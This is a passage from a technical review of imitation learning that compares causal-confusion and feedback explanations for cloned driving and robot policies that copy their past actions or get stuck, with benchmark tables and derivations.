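3. A statistical test checks whether the past values of each number improve predictions of the expert's speed. Only two of the 128 passed, and both were related to the cars in front.
4. A small network uses the last three values of these two numbers to predict the next speed. A controller applies throttle if the prediction is above the current speed and brakes otherwise.

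A stopped car therefore receives throttle as soon as the predicted speed rises above zero, even if its last action was to brake.

Step 3 uses Granger causality, which measures whether one series helps predict another. It can identify causes only under further assumptions, mainly that the data include every variable that affects both series. That assumption is doubtful here because the images omit traffic lights. Samsami and colleagues argue that the omission made little difference in their busy test towns, where another car was usually in front at a light. Their car could start when the one ahead did, but on an empty road it would have no information about the light.

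Each policy drove 100 routes in the training town and 100 in a new town. A route counted as an inertia failure if the car's speed was almost zero for at least 15 seconds before the time limit, and as a collision if the route ended in a crash with another car.

| Policy | Inertia, training town | Collisions, training town | Inertia, new town | Collisions, new town |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
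| Deep Imitative Model, the path planner alone | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Robust Imitative Planning | 42% | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| Causal Imitative Model | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |
| The same, using all 128 numbers | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |
| The same, with an ordinary VAE | 77% | 4% | 68% | 12% |

The car with constant speed never got stuck but crashed on most routes, so a low inertia rate alone does not show that a car drives well. The Causal Imitative Model reduced both inertia and collisions compared with the two earlier planners. Its causal test probably did not reduce inertia, because the version that used all 128 numbers got stuck slightly less often. The test may have helped prevent collisions, although differences of 4 and 7 routes out of 100 are small.

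Withholding the car's speed was not enough either. The version in the last row of the table predicted the next speed without the current one, yet it got stuck on most routes. Its ordinary VAE mixed different aspects of the scene in each number, and the selected numbers may not have represented the car ahead clearly enough. Like the small network that Codevilla and colleagues tried, the policy stayed stopped when it had poor information about when to start.

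### Training a policy on the reasons for stopping

Cultrera and colleagues let their policy see its previous commands but gave it better information about the scene. Their network receives an image, the car's speed, and the steering, throttle and brake commands from the previous step. A first stage estimates how much the expert is slowing or stopping for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and passes this estimate to a second stage, which chooses the new commands. Codevilla and colleagues' dataset already contains these reasons for slowing, because the program that drove the car recorded them. Training also adds random noise to the speed and previous commands, which makes the shortcut of copying the last action less reliable.

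Cultrera and colleagues compared this network with a version that lacked the first stage, testing both in the training town. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in an inertia failure, by the 8-second definition.

| Traffic | Familiar weather, one stage | Familiar weather, two stages | New weather, one stage | New weather, two stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Empty | 17 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
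| Regular | 9 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Dense | 16 | 6 | 22 | 4 |

Red-light violations fell from 38% to 14% in the empty town with familiar weather, so the improvement did not come from ignoring traffic lights. Inertia was most common in the empty town with new weather, where a traffic light is often the only cue for starting. Cultrera and colleagues suggest that the movement of other vehicles helps the car restart in busier settings.

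Cultrera and colleagues give no inertia rates for the new town, where the earlier timeouts increased most. Their method's success rates in the new town and weather were close to those of CILRS: 84% versus 90% for CILRS in the empty town, 58% versus 56% in regular traffic, and 28% versus 24% in dense traffic. The method also needs labels for why the expert stopped. A simulator can supply these automatically, but for recordings of human drivers someone would have to add them or write software to infer them.

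Cultrera and colleagues examined 50 episodes of apparent inertia at traffic lights to find out why some cars still got stuck. They took the part of the image that the network weighted most and searched the training data for regions with similar features. When the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light in 56% of cases, a pedestrian crossing in 18% and a vehicle in 3%. They conclude that some apparent inertia is a visual error, in which the network responds to a green light as if it were a reason to stop.

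The two explanations are hard to separate. In the training data, a car at a stop line is usually waiting at a red light, so a network that learned to associate that view with waiting could produce similar features for red and green lights. This would be the static-view shortcut, but it would also look like a visual error. Cultrera and colleagues show an example in which the car starts correctly and the closest matches are green lights, but they do not report how often this happens. Their analysis is compatible with the objection to speed prediction but does not test it, because their network does not predict speed from the image.

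### Stopping in current driving models

Many recent driving models are end-to-end networks, trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. The usual closed-loop test for them is Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, each with one difficult situation. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) reports how much time eight driving systems spent at 0.1 m/s or less.

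| System | Time stationary (%) | Success rate (%) | Driving score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VAD | 47.64 | 17.89 | 46.18 |
| UniAD | 45.67 | 10.96 | 37.58 |
| SimLingo | 32.16 | 71.23 | 87.68 |
| CaRL | 24.76 | 57.27 | 81.82 |
| Orion | 23.07 | 51.14 | 75.33 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.43 | 91.19 | 96.59 |
| TFv6 | 19.83 | 85.91 | 94.47 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.08 | 70.00 | 87.17 |

PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules and uses simulator information that a real car would lack, succeeds on 91% of routes while standing still for about a fifth of the time. Much of that waiting is presumably necessary. VAD and UniAD, both from 2023, stand still for more than twice the share of time that PDM-Lite does and succeed far less often. TFv6, the latest version of TransFuser, is close to PDM-Lite on both measures, so there is no sign in these averages that it stops too much.

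Getting stuck remains common in some end-to-end models, but these figures do not show how much of it is due to inertia. A car can also get stuck by driving into an obstacle, and UniAD steers poorly. Bench2Drive's standard controller often replaces a model's steering with its own. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues prevented this on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76. Recording the throttle during each stop, as in Codevilla and colleagues' definition, would help distinguish a car that cannot move from one whose model is not applying the throttle. Changing the speed reading while the car is stuck at a green light would then test whether that reading is keeping it there.

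Benchmark scores can also hide long stops. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that an earlier CARLA protocol multiplies the driving score by 0.7 each time the car is penalized for driving too slowly. Bench2Drive removes this penalty from the driving score and allows more time. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the benchmark reports speed separately as "efficiency", which compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route. UniAD and VAD have efficiency scores of 135% and 153%, although both stand still for almost half the time.

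Bench2Drive's comfort score even rewards stopping. It divides the drive into one-second segments and checks each for sudden changes in motion, so a stationary car passes every check. Across the eight systems, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between comfort score and time spent stationary, and the two systems that stood still longest scored highest. When they corrected errors in the calculation and scored comfort by distance instead of time, the correlation fell to 0.06.

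A car that never restarts loses points for the part of the route it does not complete, but a car that eventually moves can wait much longer than necessary with little effect on its driving score. SimLingo stood still 32% of the time and SparseDriveV2 7%, yet their driving scores differ by only half a point.

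## Causal confusion or feedback: two explanations and their tests

When a car in CARLA stays stopped, it is often unclear whether the policy is copying its last action or misreading the scene. To avoid this ambiguity, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to one policy's input and compared that policy with one that lacked it. They concluded that cloned policies fail because they misidentify what causes the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues instead attribute the failures to feedback, in which a policy's actions change its later inputs. The two explanations call for different remedies, and both need amending when the expert knows something the learner does not.

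### Adding the previous action on purpose

De Haan and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that receives the whole camera image can predict the expert's braking from this light. In closed loop, however, the light comes on only after the network brakes, as with the trail in the ChauffeurNet example, so the car may drive on towards a pedestrian. If a mask covers the dashboard, the network has to learn from the road. The network with more information drives worse, and De Haan and colleagues treat this as the telltale sign that it has misidentified the cause of the expert's braking.

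The car example is hypothetical, but they ran the same comparison on five standard tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and Pong, Enduro and UpNDown are Atari video games. For MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action to the list of numbers that describes the state. In the comparison condition, they replaced it with random noise so that both inputs had the same length. For the Atari games, they printed a symbol for the previous action onto the image and compared this with the unaltered image.

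Every policy had an error close to zero on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the reward of policies trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's, while policies given that input needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played.

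This is stronger evidence of copying than the reprinted Grand Theft Auto figures, because the added input contains only the previous action. The case is also artificial, because these policies received the exact action and did not have to infer it from images.

### One policy for every mask

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem in terms of interventions. An intervention, written $do(X)$, sets a variable $X$ from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. Switching the brake light on by hand would not make the expert brake, so a policy that had learned $p(A \mid do(X))$, the expert's action when someone sets the input, would ignore the light.

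Standard statistical tests could not find the true causes from the recordings. These tests check whether a variable still helps predict the expert's action after accounting for the previous state and action. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the copied action shared 0.654. After accounting for the previous step, the true causes fell to 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the copied action to 0.027, the highest of the three. The true causes had almost nothing left to add because the previous state and action fully determine the car's next state.

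Their method therefore trains first and looks for the causes afterwards:

1. For each training example, draw a random mask $G$ of zeros and ones that hides about half of the input variables.
2. Give the network both the masked input and the mask, and train it to predict the expert's action. This minimises $\mathbb{E}_G[\ell(f_\phi([X \odot G, G]), A)]$, where $\odot$ multiplies each variable by its entry in the mask.
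3. Treat each mask as a separate policy, and use a small number of interventions to choose one.

With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ masks: 8 for MountainCar, 16,384 for Hopper's 14 variables and about a billion for the 30 variables that describe a Pong image. Trying them all is impractical, so the method gives each variable its own weight and updates the weights by linear regression after each trial. This assumes that each variable helps or harms the policy independently of the others.

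The interventions take one of two forms. With expert queries, the method runs a mixture of the masked policies and queries the expert for the right action in the states where those policies disagree most. With trial runs, it runs one masked policy for a whole episode and records the total reward.

On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs nearly closed the gap with the policies that never received the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the learner's runs from the expert's, and rewards the learner for runs that the second network classifies as the expert's. De Haan and colleagues also checked that the masks chosen through trial runs kept the true causes and removed the copied action. Trial runs raised the score in all three Atari games and fully closed the gap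 in Pong and UpNDown.

Expert queries also helped on MountainCar and Hopper. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward.

They also compared their method with dropout by running the same trained network with nothing hidden. This helped on MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown but not on Pong or Enduro, and on MountainCar and Hopper it helped less than choosing a mask did. These results fit the earlier two-rule argument about ChauffeurNet, since the mask in the network's input shows whether the previous action is hidden.

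### What a mask cannot remove

Masking works only if each input variable is either a cause or a distraction. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three variables by rotating them, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. For the Atari images, they used a β-VAE. The Causal Imitative Model later used the same kind of network to separate the parts of a traffic scene. Even a perfect separation may not be enough for a driving policy with several camera frames, because the car's motion is both information the policy needs and a record of its last action.

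Wen and colleagues criticized the method in 2020 for relying on an exponential number of masks, on access to the environment and on tasks where the researchers had inserted the distraction by hand. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a reward or an expert to query. The researchers choose the system's starting state, which experimenters can usually do, and use the resulting data to decide what to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a true cause, but it still needs inputs that separate cleanly. They applied it to two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a simulated arm.

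### The feedback explanation

Spencer and colleagues accept the failures but reject the causal diagnosis. A confounder is a variable that influences both an input and the expert's action, and so creates a misleading correlation between them. De Haan and colleagues assign this role to the previous state and action. But in their tasks the learner observes everything that the expert uses, and in that case

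$$P(a_t \mid do(s_t)) = P(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The expert takes the same action in a given state whether we put the system into that state or find it in the recordings. So with unlimited recordings of every state and a network able to represent the expert, behavioral cloning would learn to ignore the brake light.

On this view, the failure begins with some remaining error, caused by too little data or by a network that cannot represent the expert. Training puts this error where it costs least on the recordings, so the policy comes to rely on an input such as the previous action, and its mistakes then compound in closed loop. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty:

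- In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert, and enough data will drive the error to zero.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, it cannot, but the expert visits every state the learner will reach at least occasionally.
- In the hard regime, it cannot, and the learner also reaches states that the expert never visits.

For the middle case they propose ALICE, a family of methods that use the original recordings and a simulator. The simplest version runs the learner in the simulator to see which states it visits. It then weights each recorded state $s$ by $\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)/\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)$, which compares how often the learner and the expert visit it. If this ratio never exceeds $C$, the performance gap between ordinary cloning and the expert over $T$ steps grows at most as $TC\epsilon$. With accurate weights, ALICE reduces this to $T\epsilon$, the same growth as DAgger,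 without new expert labels.

| Explanation | More recordings | A simulator | Expert queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentified cause (de Haan and colleagues) | May not help, because the copied input still predicts the action | Trial runs can select the right inputs if there is a reward | A small number can select the right inputs |
| Feedback (Spencer and colleagues) | Enough in the easy regime | Enough in the Goldilocks regime, with no reward | Necessary in the hard regime |

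Spencer and colleagues tested the first prediction by cloning experts from 25 demonstrations, with and without the previous action in the input. The table gives rewards, and higher is better.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with previous action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 | −80.0 ± 18.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
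| Reacher | −4.4 ± 1.3 | −4.9 ± 2.4 | −4.5 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 ± 111 | 4388 ± 495 | 4338 ± 792 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 | 2919 ± 1968 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 | 4451 ± 1491 |

The previous action did no harm on MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found clear harm. Spencer and colleagues say that stronger optimization and different networks gave reasonable results where earlier papers had reported poor ones. This supports their view that the problem can disappear without any causal method. On Walker2d, however, the average reward fell by about 900 and its spread more than doubled, so the results do not show that the previous action is always harmless. Spencer and colleagues report no ALICE results on these tasks because ordinary cloning left so little room for improvement, and they call for harder benchmarks.

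Their argument depends most on the recordings containing every state. A careful driver rarely produces a frame with a pedestrian close ahead, the car at full speed and the brake light off. Longer recordings may add few such frames, and without them it is impossible to tell from the data whether the light or the pedestrian matters. Masking the light removes the need for those frames, so choosing which inputs the policy sees can help even if no true confounder exists.

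### Mistaking a guess for the expert's choice

Spencer and colleagues concede that a confounder the learner cannot observe would cause failures even with unlimited data. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's games learns, correctly, that the opened box contains the prize. When the model plays, it has to guess which box to open. If it then treats its guess as the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

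A longer version of the game shows how this leads to repetition. Suppose the prize is in each box half the time and stays in the same box for many rounds, each of which ends with a signal of "right" or "wrong". The expert opens the correct box 95% of the time and the signal is accurate 80% of the time; both rates are made up. The table covers the second round of episodes that began with box 1 and a signal of "wrong". It compares 4,000 episodes played by the expert with 4,000 in which the learner guesses first and the expert then names its own next choice.

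| | Expert made the first choice | Learner guessed first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Episodes that began with box 1 and "wrong" | 460 | 1,000 |
| Prize is in box 1 | 380 (83%) | 200 (20%) |
| Expert's next choice is box 1 | 365 (79%) | 230 (23%) |

In the expert's episodes, a signal of "wrong" is usually false, because the expert seldom opens the wrong box. After opening box 1 and receiving "wrong", a policy cloned from those episodes therefore opens box 1 again 79% of the time. An expert would reopen it that often, but the learner chose its first box at random. If the learner repeats box 1 and receives "wrong" again, its estimated probability that the prize is there rises from 83% to 96%.

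Whether it ever escapes depends on the two error rates. Call the expert's error rate $e$ and the signal's $s$, both below one half. Suppose the learner has become almost certain of the wrong box and acts as the expert would if the prize were there. In each round, the log-odds of that box then change on average by

$$(1-2e)\ln\frac{1-e}{e} - (1-2s)\ln\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

The first term is the false evidence from the learner's own choices, and the second is the real evidence from the signals. The total is positive exactly when $e < s$, so the learner stays wrong if the expert is more reliable than the signal. A better expert can therefore make latching more likely. Swamy and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their five-lever experiment, where learners that used only recordings succeeded over a wider range of signal errors when the expert made more mistakes. The boundary at $e = s$ also illustrates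 the abrupt failures described earlier.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that a policy must treat its past actions as interventions. In their words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". The corrected formula for the levers follows this rule. Each past choice must still stay in the history, because the policy can't interpret a signal of "wrong" without a record of which box it refers to.

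They also simulated a game with five arms, in which the expert chose the best arm 60% of the time. When the policy treated its own actions as evidence, it settled on the best arm in only one of three runs. It chose one wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds in the first run and a different wrong arm in 14 of 20 rounds in the third. When it treated its actions as interventions, it chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds in all three runs. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the lever experiment gave the same result over far more trials. Ortega and colleagues also apply the argument to language models, whose earlier answers become part of the text from which they predict the next one.

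### Training on the learner's own histories

Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure, counterfactual teaching, in which a neural network does not need to perform this calculation explicitly. The learner predicts the expert's action, then samples an action of its own and carries it out, and that action goes into the history. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and this answer serves only as the label for the prediction. In the two-box game, this procedure produces the right-hand column of the table, so the network learns to return to box 1 only 23% of the time.

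DAgger collects its labels in much the same way, but for a different reason. Its inventors wanted to reduce errors in unfamiliar states, and that benefit shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Ortega and colleagues point out that a hidden variable, by contrast, creates a bias that a larger network or dataset won't remove. Even a learner that predicts the expert's recorded actions as well as possible from the information it has would need labels on its own histories.

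Recordings cannot supply these labels. If a recorded expert opened box 2 and the learner opens box 1, the recording does not contain what would have followed. Another recording that begins with box 1 cannot fill the gap, because the prize may be in a different place there. Ortega and colleagues note that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem. Solving it would require further assumptions about the hidden variable, and they leave open how to build those into training.

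Swamy and colleagues prove a more general result about episodes in which a hidden context, such as the correct lever, stays fixed from start to finish. They consider the average difference in reward per step between the expert and the learner as the episode grows longer. For a learner that trains on its own histories, this gap shrinks to zero under the following conditions:

- The context becomes identifiable, meaning that a long enough history allows the learner to judge actions almost as well as if it knew the context.
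- The learner can recover from early mistakes, so the cost of correcting any one of them is no more than some constant $H$.
- The learner's class of policies includes one that eventually matches the expert, and training finds it.

If some error remains late in the episode, the gap is at most $H$ times that error. A similar guarantee covers methods such as GAIL, which run the learner in the environment but do not query the expert. The bound for behavioral cloning instead sums the errors from every step, so mistakes made before the learner could know the context still count.

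Swamy and colleagues also prove that the weaker bound for cloning is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, a learner on a cliff falls with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. Its error rate approaches zero, but the probability that it is still on the cliff after $t$ steps is also $1/(t+1)$, so it eventually falls and earns nothing more. This example has no hidden context and no way to recover. The guarantee for training on the learner's own histories fails there too, because $H$ grows with the length of the episode. Interaction with the environment is necessary to prevent latching only in the worst case, although Swamy and colleagues describe it as necessary. In their lever experiment, the recordings-only learner matched the expert at some error rates.

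They then compared behavioral cloning with DAgger on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert always received the target. In HalfCheetah, the learner received only a signal showing whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In Ant, it received no information about the target for the first 200 steps, then received the target itself. Each method had one version that used only the current state and another that also used the last few states and actions.

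Adding history lowered the average reward of the cloned policies on both robots. DAgger's reward did not fall sharply, and with history it eventually predicted the expert's actions better on its own runs. In Ant, cloning got worse with history even though the policies with history also had dropout on half of their inputs. However, DAgger collected 180 runs for HalfCheetah and 225 for Ant in addition to the 25 demonstrations that both methods used. Training time was similar, but this experiment, unlike the exact calculations with levers, cannot separate the benefit of the learner's own histories from that of more data.

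*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) describes more precisely what a learner gains from an expert with hidden knowledge. If the policy that generated the history could not observe the hidden variable, the learner learns from the expert's labels to sample a context according to its probability and act as the expert would in that context. Ortega and colleagues had derived the same strategy, known as Thompson sampling, from their interventions. The paper's guarantee covers only the kinds of history that the learner produced during training.

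The strategy's weakness is that an expert who knows the answer never demonstrates how to look for it. If a player could pay a small fee to look inside a box, the expert would never pay it, so the learner would learn from the expert's labels not to pay either, and the context might remain hidden.

A learner's own attempts can also be too poor to learn from. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) tested student models learning from a teacher with helpful extra context. Training on the student's own attempts worked better than the off-policy alternative when the student's initial accuracy was above 60%. When it was lower, training on those attempts worked much worse, and the useful behavior rarely appeared in them. Swamy and colleagues reduced this risk by training their DAgger policies on expert demonstrations first.

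### Where the disagreement is real

When the learner observes everything the expert uses, the two explanations are largely compatible, because the network can misidentify the cause and feedback can then make the resulting error grow in closed loop. One of de Haan and colleagues' own experiments supports their critics. GAIL did about equally well with and without the previous action, as one would expect if practice on the learner's own runs corrects the problem.

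Some of the terms also overlap. Spencer and colleagues use "misspecification" for a learner that cannot represent the expert, while Swamy and colleagues count missing information as one form of it. "Confounder" is even less precise. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates facts that only the expert knows from disturbances that affect the recorded actions and are correlated with the history. Cloning can reproduce these disturbances as if they were part of the expert's policy, which is a different problem from latching.

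The disagreement over remedies is more substantial. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that methods for distribution shift change where training measures the error, but not the relationship between the learner's observations and the expert's actions. In the earlier traffic-light example, the light is green in only 500 of the 100,000 recorded frames that follow a braking frame. A car that never starts would face a green light about half the time, so ALICE would give each green frame a weight of about 100 and each red frame a weight of about 0.5. This reweighting raises the probability of throttle when the camera reads green from 0.14 to 0.97.

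But these weights require a record of the light's true color. If the recordings contain only the camera's reading and the last action, all 3,470 frames with a green reading receive the same weight, and the probability stays at 0.14. A simulator can record the true color for both the expert and the learner, but ordinary recordings of human drivers may not include it. DAgger does not need this record, because the expert looks at the light and labels the frames in which the car is stuck, which directly gives a probability of 0.97.

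Hiding the previous action and treating it as an intervention are also different remedies. In MountainCar, the correct mask removes the previous action without losing useful information. In the two-box game, removing it would leave the learner with signals but no record of which box each one referred to, so it could never find the prize. Masking therefore suits tasks where the current observation is enough. If the learner has to discover something from the results of its own actions, it needs to keep the history and train on histories it produced itself.

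Copying past actions may not explain all the harm a history causes. *MOON* (2026) studies navigation policies that follow written directions and keep a history of what they have seen. After a wrong turn, this history can stop them from changing course. Most of the harm remained when the history contained only random noise or copies of the current frame. Noise contains no record of past actions, so copying cannot be the main cause in those tests. The results better fit an explanation proposed in 2026 for robots with long memories, that the recordings cover too few of the histories a policy will meet. *MOON* leaves the policy unchanged and clears its history when an alarm indicates that the policy has gone off course.

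## Simulated robots without velocity readings: measuring and removing the copied action

De Haan and colleagues gave their policies the previous action as an input. In 2020 Wen and colleagues tested whether policies still copy that action when they have to infer it from a history of observations, using simulated robots whose velocity readings they had removed. They also proposed a way to measure copying and a training method that removes the copied action from the policy's internal representation.

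### Six robots and two snapshots

The robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robot control research. Ant has four legs, Walker2d has two, Hopper has one, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and Humanoid has a human shape. These five have to move forward as fast as possible. Reacher is an arm that has to touch a randomly placed target.

The experts learned by reinforcement learning from the robot's full state, but the cloned policies received only joint positions, without velocities or external forces. Wen and colleagues used a history of two observations ($H=2$) because the change in position between them approximates velocity. The demonstrations contained 1,000 time steps for Ant, HalfCheetah and Reacher, 20,000 for Hopper and Walker2d, and 200,000 for Humanoid.

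Adding the past observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, as the earlier table on dropout shows. It lowered the reward only on Humanoid, by less than the variation between training runs. In Grand Theft Auto, by contrast, adding past positions made the driving worse. If the simulated robots' policies were copying, the harm was smaller than the benefit of knowing how fast the joints were moving.

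### Predicting each action from the nine before it

A policy that copies should produce actions that are easy to predict from its earlier ones. Wen and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. Run the expert and record its actions. Do the same for the cloned policy in closed loop.
2. For each set of recordings, train a small two-layer network to predict every action from the nine before it, without any observations.
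3. Compare the two networks' mean squared errors on runs they did not train on.

On Hopper, the prediction error was $8.60 \times 10^{-3}$ for the expert's actions and $1.07 \times 10^{-3}$ for the clone's, about eight times lower. The clone's error was lower in all six tasks, by a factor of 3.3 on HalfCheetah and 38 on Humanoid. The repetition was also visible in some clones' movements. One Walker2d clone fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

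Another measurement on Hopper shows that the clone's internal representation of the two observations contained information about the previous action that the current action alone did not provide. A network given only the expert's current action predicted the previous one with an error of $5.00 \times 10^{-3}$. When it also received the clone's representation, the error fell to $0.38 \times 10^{-3}$.

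Showing that copying caused the low rewards is harder. Wen and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's error to the clone's against the clone's share of the expert's reward, and described an inverse relation. They told the reviewers that an inverse curve fitted the plot with an $R^2$ of 0.74, but the published tables give a much looser fit, with a linear correlation of only about −0.45 across the five tasks with positive rewards. Ant is the clearest exception, since its clone had the second-largest ratio and still earned 75% of the expert's reward, the highest share of any task. Differences between tasks also affect both measures. Humanoid is hard to imitate by any method, so its clone might have earned little reward even without copying.

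Another weakness of the measure is that mean squared error depends on how much the actions vary. A robot that stands still produces nearly constant actions, which are easy to predict whatever made it stop. Low error can therefore point to the cause of a failure, but it can also result from the failure itself.

### Copying or averaging out noise?

In the published reviews of the paper by Wen and colleagues, one reviewer offered another explanation for the clones' predictable actions. Suppose the expert's action is

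$$a_t = m(s_t) + \xi_t,$$

where $m(s_t)$ depends on the state and $\xi_t$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, independent from one step to the next. No predictor that uses only past actions can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$ on the expert's runs. But a policy that minimises squared error learns to output the average action, $m(s_t)$, and leaves out the noise. Its own actions could therefore be much more predictable than the expert's even if it never copied.

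The reviewer proposed comparing the clone with one without history, since averaging would affect both. Wen and colleagues responded by training a clone on single observations that contained the full state, including velocities. The table gives the error in predicting each policy's next action from its previous nine.

| Task | Expert | Clone with one full observation | Clone with two observations of positions |
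|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant (× 10⁻²) | 6.91 | 3.56 | 0.66 |
| Hopper (× 10⁻³) | 8.60 | 2.55 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid (× 10⁻¹) | 6.93 | 6.32 | 0.18 |
| Reacher (× 10⁻⁵) | 1.46 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Walker2d (× 10⁻²) | 2.47 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| HalfCheetah (× 10⁻²) | 9.81 | 3.32 | 2.97 |

The reviewer accepted this answer, but it supports the copycat explanation much better in some tasks than in others. On Humanoid, almost all of the gap appears only when the policy has a history, as does most of the gap on Ant. On Reacher and HalfCheetah, the clone without a history is nearly as predictable as the one with it, so averaging could explain almost all of the gap. On Hopper, cloning without a history reduces the error by a factor of 3.4, and adding the history reduces it by a further factor of 2.4. The published paper and its appendix omit this comparison and report only the errors for the expert and the clone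 with a history, so the evidence for copying looks more uniform across tasks than it is.

Even this comparison does not fully separate the two explanations. Velocities and contact forces can reveal the last action, just as a speed reading does in CARLA, so the clone without a history may also have copied. Two sets of positions give no direct information about contact forces, so the clone with a history may average over situations that the full state would distinguish. This averaging would make its actions smoother even without copying.

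Another reviewer objected that the demonstrations were unusually clean. Wen and colleagues then made the experts act at random 10% of the time and compared plain cloning with their method, which the next part explains. On Reacher, the reward was −68 ± 3 for cloning and −61 ± 10 for their method. On HalfCheetah, it was 97 ± 29 for cloning and 154 ± 82 for their method. The variation is too large to tell whether the method still helps when the expert is noisy.

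### Why the adversary receives the current action

Wen and colleagues' method splits the policy into two networks. An encoder $E$ turns the observation history into a list of numbers, the embedding $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ turns the embedding into an action. The decoder could not copy the previous action $a_{t-1}$ if the embedding contained no information about it. One could train a third network, an adversary $D$, to predict $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$, and train the encoder to make that prediction as poor as possible. The encoder would then maximise $H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t)$, the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the embedding is known.

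But this would also remove most of what the policy needs. An embedding that predicts the current action well also predicts the previous one, because the two are nearly always the same. The earlier traffic-light example shows how severe the problem is. Braking and throttle are equally common there, so the expert's current action carries one bit of information. If the embedding has no information about $a_{t-1}$, then

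$$I(e_t; a_t) \le I(e_t; a_{t-1}) + I(e_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \le 0 + H(a_t \mid a_{t-1}).$$

The action switches in only 0.5% of frames, so the last term is 0.045 bits. The embedding could therefore carry less than a twentieth of the information needed to choose the action. Even a perfect camera would not help, because the current color of the light also strongly indicates what the expert did one frame ago.

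Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the adversary the expert's current action as well, which is why they call it a target-conditioned adversary. The encoder now maximises

$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t).$$

The adversary already has the information that the current action carries about the previous one, so the encoder gains nothing by removing it from the embedding. The encoder has to remove only the additional information about $a_{t-1}$. An embedding containing only the correct current action would meet this goal perfectly.

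When the policy cannot predict perfectly, the goal affects where its errors fall. Among frames in which the expert applies throttle, a copycat is always right if the previous frame was throttle and always wrong if it was braking. A policy that uses only the camera and misreads the light 3% of the time is right in 97% of frames in both cases. Once the expert's current action is known, this policy's output gives no further information about the previous action, so it meets the condition. In closed loop, it starts as soon as it detects a green light. But it makes errors in 3% of recorded frames, six times as many as the copycat, so a method that achieves the goal can look worse on recordings.

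The condition can also remove useful evidence. When camera faults last for many frames, a change in the reading from red to green is a useful clue, as explained earlier, but it also indicates that the expert was probably braking one frame ago. The condition therefore penalizes an encoder for recording the change, even though the policy would be using the scene and not copying.

### The full objective

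The complete method adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much of the observation history reaches the decoder. Wen and colleagues write the training objective as

$$\min_{E,F}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_{e_t},a_t),a_{t-1}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error.

- The term $\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t)$ is the ordinary imitation error, which the encoder and decoder reduce.
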